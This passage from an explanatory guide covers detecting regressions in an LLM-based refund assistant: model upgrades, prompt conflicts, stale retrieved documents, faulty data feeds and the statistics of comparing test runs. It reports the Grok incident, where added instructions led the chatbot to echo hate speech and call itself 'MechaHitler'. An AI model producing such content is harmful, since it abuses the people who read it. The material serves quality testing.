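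Neither method shows what changed or whether the change matters. New server software could set off an alarm without affecting any refunds. A limit on reply length could cause harm even though the first token stays the same. When an alarm goes off, the shop should run its own test set.

### Why it can still pay to upgrade early

Staying with an old version can also be risky, because it has faults of its own. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests of the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. A team that delayed that switch to avoid regressions would have kept exposing its users to the more harmful model.

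A team that puts off switching models will still have to switch eventually. A team still using the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o has to leave it by January 14, 2027, and OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, is two generations newer. A team that moved in smaller steps would have had fewer differences to deal with at a time. If a step failed, it could also have gone back to the old version, as OpenAI did in April 2025, as long as that version hadn't been shut down.

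The case is strongest for testing a new model promptly, and testing it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt it. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the current and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. Kus says executives often assume a newer model will give better results, but that this is often untrue.

New failures can easily cancel out the savings from a lower price. If the refund assistant's 20 cents per request all goes to the model's provider, a 20% price cut saves the shop $400 per 10,000 requests. Each failed pattern-breaking case costs the shop $150, so three more such failures in those 10,000 requests would wipe out the saving.

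## What can go wrong when the instructions, settings or data change?

A dated snapshot keeps the refund assistant's model the same, but the shop can still make the assistant worse by adding a line to the system prompt, lowering a setting to save money, or uploading a new returns policy. Any of these changes can cause a regression, but because each one looks small, people may be tempted to test it less than they would a new model.

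### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become less intelligent and more forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes didn't affect developers who used the same models directly through the API.

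| In force (2026) | Change | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | Shorter waits |
| March 26 to April 10 | Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumes an idle session | Faster, cheaper resumption |
| April 16 to April 20 | A length limit in the system prompt | Less wordy output |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model thinks. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was much faster on most tasks at medium effort and only slightly less intelligent, so Anthropic made medium the default. The tests had detected the loss of intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic added several notices to remind them, but most stayed on medium. After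 more complaints, Anthropic made high effort the default again.

The deletion fault was an ordinary programming bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made an edit. If a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared old reasoning on every later turn and left only the latest block. The model continued without its reasons for earlier actions, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up some customers' allowances faster, because the system had to reprocess text that would otherwise have been cached.

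This change had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later ran its automatic review tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could see all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic said it would give the tool access to more repositories and have more of its staff use the exact version customers get.

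Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. The new line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of tests showed no regression, so Anthropic released the line with the model. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit. It doesn't say what that test measured or how many others it ran. One bad result among many could be chance, although a similar drop in two models makes that less likely.

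Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also said it would wait before releasing any change that might reduce intelligence, and then release it gradually.

The dates in the table help explain why the complaints were so hard to interpret. A user who resumed an old session on April 1 could have had both the lower effort and the deletion bug, while someone who started a new session had only the lower effort. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three changes was in effect. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

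Some users collected better evidence than general impressions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but it is consistent with the symptoms Laurenzo reported. Anthropic says users who sent specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults.

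The shop can learn from the deletion bug by testing interrupted conversations. In one test, the customer reports a cracked lamp, leaves for two hours, and comes back with the photo.

### Sensible instructions that conflict

System prompts tend to grow because it's easier to add a line after each complaint than to work out which old lines are still needed. Each addition may be reasonable on its own but interfere with an earlier one.

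A ten-line prompt that made the model spell out the task had worked well on the car-wash question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) put the same reasoning instructions into the system prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. That system prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. With the short prompt alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a follow-up. With the long prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

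Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the model to answer before reasoning. In one test, the reply began "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't check it by removing those lines. The experiment also used only one question, which has little to do with job interviews. Still, it shows that a successful test of an instruction by itself is weak evidence of how the instruction will work in a full system prompt.

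An instruction can also conflict with what the task requires. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a tool that revised an agent's instructions in rounds. After the first round, the agent scored 0.80. The tool then added an instruction to write a best estimate when unsure of a value, since "an approximate value is better than a missing one." The score fell to 0.58. In 12 of the 13 newly failed tasks, the agent had filled in a cell that was supposed to stay empty. A refund assistant with the same instruction might give customers a helpful estimate of a delivery date, but it might also guess an order number.

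### Removing one line at a time

An ablation means removing one part of a system and running the same tests again to see what that part contributes. For a system prompt, the procedure is:

1. Run the test set with the full prompt.
2. Remove one line, keep everything else the same, and run the test set again.
3. Put the line back and remove the next one.
4. Compare each result with the full prompt's, slice by slice.

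If the pass rate rises when a line is missing, that line was doing harm.

This gets expensive. If the shop's prompt has 60 lines and it runs each of its 200 test cases three times, it needs 36,000 trials, which cost $7,200 at 20 cents each. It can save money by first removing blocks of ten lines, which takes 3,600 trials, and then testing the ten lines in the most harmful block, which takes 6,000. The total comes to $1,920. (Either way, the full prompt costs another $120.)

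Removing one line at a time can mislead when lines overlap. If two lines both tell the assistant to be brief, removing either one may change nothing, so both look harmless. Removing them together would show their effect. The block method catches this only if both lines are in the same block.

Ablation also helped to explain why Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. According to xAI's statement, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces, the company changed some software that feeds into the chatbot at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, and accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, and xAI switched the chatbot off at about 3:13 pm, some 16 hours after the change.

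The statement, as quoted by Willison (2025), says xAI used ablations to find three responsible lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. Together they led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports a comment from Musk that fits this explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI published no scores, though, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

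xAI says it normally tests the model first and then the whole chatbot, including its system prompt. But it doesn't say that it ran those tests on this software update. Testing the prompt that developers had approved wouldn't have helped, because users were getting a different one. Afterwards, xAI deleted the old instructions and re-ran simulations of the posts that had set off the bad replies. The refund shop can guard against the same mistake by recording the complete text that reaches the model and comparing it with the approved prompt after every software update.

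Comparing two versions of a prompt before release takes little code. In OpenAI's *Evals API Use-case* (2025), a developer has a model summarise ten groups of phone notifications, then repeats the test with a prompt designed to produce needlessly long summaries. The score drops sharply, as intended. But the instructions for the model judge cover only whether a summary is "concise and snappy", so a snappy summary could still pass if it left out the alert about an unauthorised login in one of the groups.

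### How much does wording matter?

Changes that keep the meaning the same can also affect the result. In a paper last updated in October 2026, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in well-known tests without changing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost to the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

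| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around it | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| A paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

A few stray characters lowered the small Llama model's score by more than 20 points but barely affected the two commercial models. Typos lowered the scores of all three. Having Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy, but its average loss from changes to words shrank only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

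These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because the researchers ran each version once and some answers would have changed anyway. But the paraphrases may understate it, because GPT-4o wrote them and may have tidied up the language. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and both commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, a shop whose staff write all the test messages in perfect English will probably get a higher score than it would with its customers' messages.

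More trials with the same wording won't reveal this problem. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to choose 20 genes from a list, using two prompts that meant nearly the same thing. Some models answered each prompt very consistently but chose largely different genes for the two. The shop should therefore test a few alternative wordings of any important instruction.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 variations of prompts and found that when prompts scored higher on average, their scores also varied less when the style changed. This may be partly arithmetic, since a prompt that scores 98% has little room to vary. But if the pattern holds more widely, improving a prompt's average score will often make it more stable too.

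### Documents that no longer apply

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. A search step looks for documents that seem relevant to the user's message, and the harness adds them to the model's input. This lets a shop change its returns policy without changing the model, but the retrieved documents can also cause the assistant to give wrong answers.

Sometimes a document needed for the answer is missing. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, describe an eligibility question that depends on four conditions when the search finds only two. The answer will be incomplete however well the model uses what it received. A shop could cause this by deleting an old page with the only explanation of how to return a gift.

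Giving a model an outdated document can be worse than giving it none. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where an official answer had changed. They asked models each question without documents and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly. Then they added one genuine but outdated document and asked again.

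| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost, neutral instructions | 30% | 37% |
| Correct answers lost, instructed to follow the document | 66% | 75% |

The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so their difficulty was in noticing when a document no longer applied. More capable models can have the same problem. In a further test, of the 83 medical questions that GPT-5.5 answered correctly without an outdated document, it got 74 wrong when given one.

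For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. On the earlier date the old document still applied, and on the later date it didn't. Showing the dates alone made little difference. But when the prompt gave the date the old rule stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The large Llama model switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. This task was easier than the main experiment because the models chose between two answers, but adding an end date takes little work. An old returns page should say "This policy applied until August 31, 2026", since a publication date alone doesn't show whether the page is still valid. Removing the page from the search is safer, unless customers with older orders still need it.

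The search step is unlikely to tell old and new versions of a document apart by itself. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions look almost equally relevant to a question about the deadline. The paper cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions and answered 90% of questions correctly in one test, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

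### A larger search index

Adding documents can change answers even if none of them is outdated, because the search returns only a few results and new documents push out old ones. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured this with 400 general-knowledge questions. They kept the model, prompt and search method the same but expanded the collection of web pages from one part to seven. The system retrieved eight documents for each question, and on average only 1.2 of the original eight were still among the results after the expansion.

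Ning and Li collected two answers to each question from each version of the system, so that they could subtract the ordinary variation between trials:

extra change = disagreement between versions − disagreement within a version

Answers from different versions disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, and repeated answers from the same version disagreed 10.9% of the time, so the larger index accounted for about 10 percentage points of the disagreement. Accuracy fell by just 1.5 points, so a team that checked only accuracy could easily have missed the change in answers.

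On 40 of the 400 questions, both answers agreed before the expansion and both agreed on something else afterwards. When asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system switched from the Devastator to the Executor, which is a different ship. It also improved on some questions, for example by naming an actor it had previously failed to identify. For 35 of the 40 questions, the scoring program had marked all four answers as wrong, so the accuracy score couldn't register the change at all. (Some of those answers may have been right, because the program rejected longer answers that merely contained the expected one.)

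In a second test with 200 trivia questions, only five answers switched in this way and accuracy rose slightly. The size of the effect depends on the questions. Both tests used a general collection of web pages, so a shop with 50 well-kept help pages may see much less change, but it should still compare individual answers as well as the total after it rebuilds its index.

### A feed with the wrong values

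The refund assistant also depends on structured data, such as a courier feed that lists each order's delivery date. If the courier starts sending dates as day/month instead of month/day, a parcel that arrived on March 4 appears to have arrived on April 3. The assistant will refund the delivery fee for a delay that never happened, and its reply will look sensible.

Cloudflare (2025), whose network handles traffic for many websites, described a real failure of this kind. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be a program rather than a person. The model reads a file listing the traits it uses, and the network gets a new copy every few minutes. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows. The duplicates increased the file from its usual 60 or so traits to more than 200, which was over the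 software's limit.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic-handling software. The newer version crashed and returned error pages. The older one kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have blocked many real people. The error pages were easy to notice, but a system that checked only whether a score had arrived could have accepted the zeros as genuine.

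Ordinary software checks can catch many such faults before the data reaches the model. The shop can reject a delivery date that comes before the order date, and raise an alarm if the share of late parcels jumps from 5% to 40% overnight. The jump might be real, for example after a snowstorm, so somebody needs to check before turning off refunds.

### Different users

Sometimes nothing in the system changes except the people it serves. Hospitals learned this in 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared its alerts before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19:

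| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That could explain why a larger share of them set off an alert, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though there were 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct, so their figures don't prove that the model had become less accurate. Even correct alerts can overwhelm staff, and many of the procedures that followed an alert were designed for bacterial infections.

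A change in users may not show up in the results of a fixed test set. Suppose the refund assistant's pass rates stay at 95% on typical cases, 60% on ambiguous ones and 40% on pattern-breaking ones. After a holiday sale, typical cases fall from 90% to 80% of requests, while ambiguous ones rise from 8% to 15% and pattern-breaking ones from 2% to 5%. The assistant then handles 87% of requests properly, down from 91%, and the cost of failures per 10,000 requests rises from $23,000 to $52,600. Its raw score on the shop's 200 test cases is still 68%. The shop will detect the decline only if it keeps labelling random samples of real requests.

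### Finding the cause when several things changed

Badagi and colleagues, of the consultancy Thoughtworks, advise changing one thing at a time. A team that wants a new model and a new prompt should test the new model with the old prompt first, then change the prompt. This is a good way to find what caused a change in results, but as Ma and colleagues' experiment showed, a poor result with the old prompt isn't enough reason to reject the new model.

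Testing one change at a time can also miss faults that need two changes. Say the shop adds the instruction "Follow the help pages exactly", and in the same week somebody accidentally puts an old returns page back into the search index. The table gives invented pass rates for questions about the returns deadline:

| | Current page only | Old page in the index too |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 94% | 70% |
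| New prompt | 96% | 35% |

The new prompt alone raises the pass rate by 2 points, and the old page alone lowers it by 24. If the effects added up, the pass rate with both would be 72%, but it is 35%. The combination causes the other 37-point drop, much as instructions to follow the document doubled the damage in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment. A team that had tested the new prompt on the original index would have approved it. OpenAI had a similar problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

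Testing every combination of *k* changes takes 2^*k* versions of the system, so three changes need eight and six need 64. A cheaper method usually works:

1. Restore every part to its state when the failing cases last passed, and run them again. If they still fail, something else has changed, or the earlier passes were luck.
2. Go back to the current system and restore one part at a time. Note which restorations help.
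3. Put each suspect into the old system by itself. If it causes the failure there too, it's enough on its own. If it doesn't, the failure needs a combination, and the team should test the suspects in pairs.

In the example, removing the old page from the current system raises the pass rate from 35% to 96%, while restoring the old prompt instead raises it to 70%. The page is the first thing to fix, and the instruction also needs review.

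When a system uses retrieval, the team can also test the model without the search by giving it the right document by hand. If the answer is now correct, the search probably caused the error. If it's still wrong, the model ignored or misread the document, or an instruction interfered. Badagi and colleagues recommend always scoring the two steps separately, since a correct final answer doesn't show that the search worked.

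For this kind of investigation, the shop needs a record of every response that includes the model snapshot, the full prompt, the settings, the retrieved documents and the relevant fields from each feed. It can then sort failures by version and look for what they share. If nearly all the forgetful conversations had resumed after an hour's break, for instance, the shop would know to check how the system handles resumed conversations.

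Without such a pattern, people may settle on the wrong explanation. During Cloudflare's failure, the network kept recovering and breaking down again because only some of the database machines had the new permissions, and each new file could come from a machine with or without them. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence. Staff at first suspected an attack. They ended the main disruption by stopping new files and restoring an earlier one. A team can often go back to the last good version before it fully understands the fault, as long as it keeps a copy of the bad one to study.

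### A wrong answer or an outdated answer key

A test may also fail because its reference, the expected answer, is out of date. Suppose the shop extends its deadline for reporting damage from 14 days to 30. In one test case, a customer reports a broken vase on day 20, and the reference is still a refusal.

| Assistant's response | Verdict with the old reference | Verdict under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
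| Refunds the vase | Fail | Right |
| Refuses the refund | Pass | Wrong |

The refund looks like a regression, so someone will probably notice it. The refusal is more dangerous because the test still passes, which gives nobody a reason to investigate.

The reference answers in public tests can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined questions whose answers change over time and found that 24% to 64% of them, depending on the test, had outdated reference answers by July 2025. Models with more recent knowledge were more likely to lose marks for correct answers, so a newer model could seem less accurate than an older one.

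To tell the two apart, someone has to compare the response with the policy that applied on the date in the test case. This is easier if each reference includes its source and the dates when it was valid. The team can then correct the reference and regrade the stored responses from both versions of the assistant.

The date matters because a newer rule doesn't always apply. If the vase arrived before the shop extended the deadline, and the extension covers only later deliveries, a refusal is still correct. A refusal is also correct if a test case supplies the old policy and asks the assistant to apply it. But if the case is meant to represent a customer writing today, and the harness still supplies last year's policy, the shop needs to replace both the policy and the reference answer. Otherwise the assistant could pass by following a rule the shop has abandoned.

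## How can a real decline be told from chance?

Suppose the shop changes a line in the system prompt and runs its 200 test cases again. The old version passed 136 and the new one passes 130, a drop from 68% to 65%. The answer key is up to date and the grader is the same. The new line may have made the assistant worse, or the old version might also have scored 130 on another run.

### Why scores move when nothing has changed

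Much of the movement in scores comes from the model choosing randomly among likely continuations. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, but even then its answers can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick a different one when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

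*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (summarized on OpenAI's forum) describes a test in which standard software gave 80 different responses to 1,000 runs of the same prompt. After the researchers removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the software ran more slowly.

Another 200 messages from the same traffic would also give a different score, even if the assistant's answer to each message never varied. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that this variation matters only if the team wants to generalise beyond the cases tested. The shop can ignore it when measuring how the assistant does on these 200 messages, but has to allow for it when predicting how the assistant will do with customers. For that prediction, a score of 136 out of 200 is compatible with a true pass rate from 61% to 74%.

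The grader can also add variation. In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025), when model judges rescored the same text, 75.5% of pairs of scores matched on one measure. Kaplan used a simpler set of categories, and the grader repeated its label 98.5% of the time. The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, so adding questions would have improved precision more than improving the grader.

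### Running the unchanged system twice

The first step is to test the old version again and compare the two sets of results. Any difference is noise, and its size shows how much a new version's score could move by chance.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, did this on a large scale. They gave 500 software-repair tasks to twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, and ran each combination ten times. The gap between its best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Here are some of the results:

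| Model and harness | Temperature | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.8% | 25.2% |

A developer who ran Qwen3-32B once before a change and once after it could have reported a five-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

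Setting the temperature to zero didn't make these agents' scores steadier. In one pair of runs at zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The two runs made different searches, and only the second repaired the fault. The lower temperature also cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because it changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

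These are open-weight models from 2025. The amount of noise varies a lot between tests, so a team can't rely on somebody else's noise figure. For *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred model, almost 90% of results varied by less than a point over three runs, and results on the smallest test sets tended to vary most. But in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues ran the same agent on the same 95 tasks 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. That is roughly the spread to expect if the agent had an independent 69% chance of passing each task. Part of the spread came from the model judge, which wrote new grading criteria for each run.

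The total can also stay nearly the same while many individual results change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, given the same 18 flawed engineering problems twice, rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but changed its verdict on 7.

It's best to run the old and new versions at about the same time, since Kaplan found that scores for an unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers.

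### Which cases changed?

The two totals, 136 and 130, don't show what happened to each case, which is the most useful evidence. A broken case is a negative flip, and a repaired case is one that newly passes. A net loss of six passes could come from 12 broken cases and 6 repaired ones, or from 6 broken cases and no repairs.

The psychologist and statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of before-and-after data in 1947. It ignores the cases where both versions got the same verdict, because they don't favour either version. If the change made no difference overall, each changed verdict is equally likely to be a break or a repair. The test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then occur by chance.

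With 12 breaks and 6 repairs, there are 18 tosses and 2^18 = 262,144 equally likely sequences. Of these, 31,180 have 12 or more heads. Doubling the result allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction:

*p* = 2 × 31,180 / 262,144 ≈ 0.24

With 6 breaks and no repairs, only one sequence in 2^6 = 64 is all heads:

*p* = 2 × 1/64 ≈ 0.03

An unchanged assistant would produce a split as uneven as 12 to 6 about a quarter of the time, so that result is weak evidence of a decline. It would produce 6 to 0, or the reverse, only 3% of the time, so by the usual threshold of 0.05 this drop is statistically significant. (The *p*-value is not the chance that the assistant is unchanged. That also depends on how likely the change was to do harm in the first place.)

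A test that uses only the totals treats the two runs as if they used different cases, so it gives the same *p*-value, about 0.5, in both situations.

The same calculation shows that the invented model upgrade's overall gain and its loss on typical cases could both be due to chance. The upgrade raised the shop's score from 136 to 146 by repairing 25 cases and breaking 15, which gives a *p*-value of 0.15. On typical cases it repaired 2 and broke 8, which gives a *p*-value of 0.11.

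Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested whether cheaper ways of running a model had damaged it. They used a version of McNemar's test that looks only for declines, which halves these *p*-values. When they repeated the same command on about 25,000 questions at temperature zero, 1.31% of the verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. Two methods of compressing the model's calculations then changed about 9% of the verdicts each. With one, newly wrong and newly right answers nearly cancelled out. With the other, accuracy fell by 0.79 points (*p* ≈ 0.00002). Since the two methods changed almost the same number of verdicts, only the direction of the changes showed which one had damaged the model.

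### How many cases does it take?

The number of cases needed to detect a drop depends on how many verdicts change, because changes in both directions hide the drop. For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a good approximation is

cases needed = 7.85 × share of verdicts that change / drop²

| Real drop | If 10% of verdicts change | If 20% change |
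|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 |

Miller reaches a similar figure of 969 questions for detecting a three-point difference. With 200 cases and 9% of verdicts changing, as in the 12-to-6 result, the shop can reliably detect only drops of about 6 points or more.

Repeating trials helps, but only with part of the problem. If *K* is the number of trials per case, the variance of the average score is

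(variance between cases + variance between trials / *K*) / number of cases

Running more trials per question shrinks only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, raising *K* from 1 to 10 trials on each of 198 questions cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, running one trial on each of 1,980 different questions would cut it to 4.2 points with the same total number of trials.

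New cases are better than more trials of the same cases, but somebody has to write and check them, while another trial costs the shop 20 cents. Zhou, Wen and Choi (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that two or three runs are enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. They also warn against treating five trials of one case as five cases. On their programming test, doing so made the margin of error for new problems about half as wide as it should have been. The shop should average the trials for each case, then compare the two versions' averages case by case.

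Repeated runs of a fixed test set can detect small changes if the question is only about performance on those cases. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at typical noise levels, detecting a two-point difference on their 500 tasks would take 9 runs of each version, and detecting a one-point difference would take 36.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping cases whose verdict never changes. They ran a model ten times on about 12,000 questions and removed the 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The rest contained more than 85% of the verdicts that changed when the model was compressed. This works for small changes to one model. It would be risky when upgrading to a new model, since most of the regressions in Ma and colleagues' study were on cases that had been answered consistently.

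### Related cases and too many slices

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 6 broken cases are three wordings each of two complaints, and the wordings of each complaint tend to pass or fail together. The shop then has only two independent breaks, and the *p*-value rises from 0.03 to 0.5. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the margin of error three times as wide on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Treating each group of related cases as one unit corrects for this.

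Checking many slices creates the opposite risk of false alarms. If the shop checks 20 independent slices and none has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of slices, so each slice needs a *p*-value below 0.0025. With no repairs, the shop would then need at least ten breaks in a slice instead of six. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

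Trying many versions on the same test set causes a similar problem, because one of them is likely to score well by chance. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated 100 candidate versions that were all slightly worse than the allowed limit. When they tested every candidate on the same data at the usual 5% level, at least one passed in 97.5% of simulations. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A team that has tried 100 prompts should pick one and test it again on fresh cases.

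### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A non-significant result may mean that the new version is as good as the old one, or that the test was too small to show a decline. With five cases, the *p*-value is 0.06 even if the new version breaks all of them. A team that releases whenever it finds no significant harm therefore has an incentive to test less.

A non-inferiority test turns the burden of proof around. The team first decides how large a drop it could accept, called the margin, and releases the new version only if the data rule out anything worse. If *b* cases broke, *c* were repaired and there are *n* in total, the largest drop that the data don't rule out is roughly

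(*b* − *c*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The 1.645 gives 95% confidence on the side that matters. Here are the shop's two possible results, with a margin of 6 points:

| | 12 broke, 6 repaired | 6 broke, none repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Measured drop | 3 points | 3 points |
| McNemar *p*-value | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Largest drop not ruled out | 6.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Within the 6-point margin? | Not shown | Yes |

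The significant drop passes because, although there is good evidence that the version with 6 breaks is worse, there is also good evidence that it isn't much worse. The non-significant drop fails because the 12-to-6 result is consistent with anything from no decline to quite a large one.

Zhang and colleagues simulated both rules on 32 slices with 512 cases each. One slice had declined by 2.2 points, and the margin was 2. The rule that tests for significant harm released the bad version in 99.7% of simulations, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. With only one slice, the first rule released it in 92.7%. Its error rate rose with more slices because the correction for false alarms makes harm harder to prove. The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction if every slice has to pass. The decline in this simulation was only 0.2 points past the margin, but the significant-harm rule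 can also miss large declines. In another of their examples, the true drop is 20 points, the margin is 5, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 10. The significant-harm rule releases that version 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

Good versions often fail too. In a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues' procedure had too little data and kept the old model every time, even when the new one was better on average. If 9% of verdicts change, the shop would need about 620 cases for an 80% chance of showing that an equally good version is within 3 points of the old one. With 200 cases, it has to accept a wider margin, run more trials, or rely more on people reading the responses.

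### Do ordinary statistics suit small test sets?

Miller recommends the usual textbook interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised test sets have too few cases to rely on it. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer questions.

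The textbook confidence interval is clearly wrong for scores near 100%. If the assistant passes 29 of 30 cases, the interval runs from 90% to an impossible 103%. If it passes all 30, the interval has zero width, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about which scores are plausible and updates it with the results. Both give about 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30.

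The disagreement mainly concerns small sets, since Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook method for thousands of cases and Miller's examples mostly involve large sets. For small sets, Bowyer and colleagues have the better argument, because the alternatives take no more work. The dispute doesn't affect the calculation for McNemar's test above, which uses exact coin-toss probabilities. It does affect the non-inferiority formula, whose limit of 5.0 points is a little optimistic with only 6 changed verdicts. A stricter exact calculation gives 5.8.

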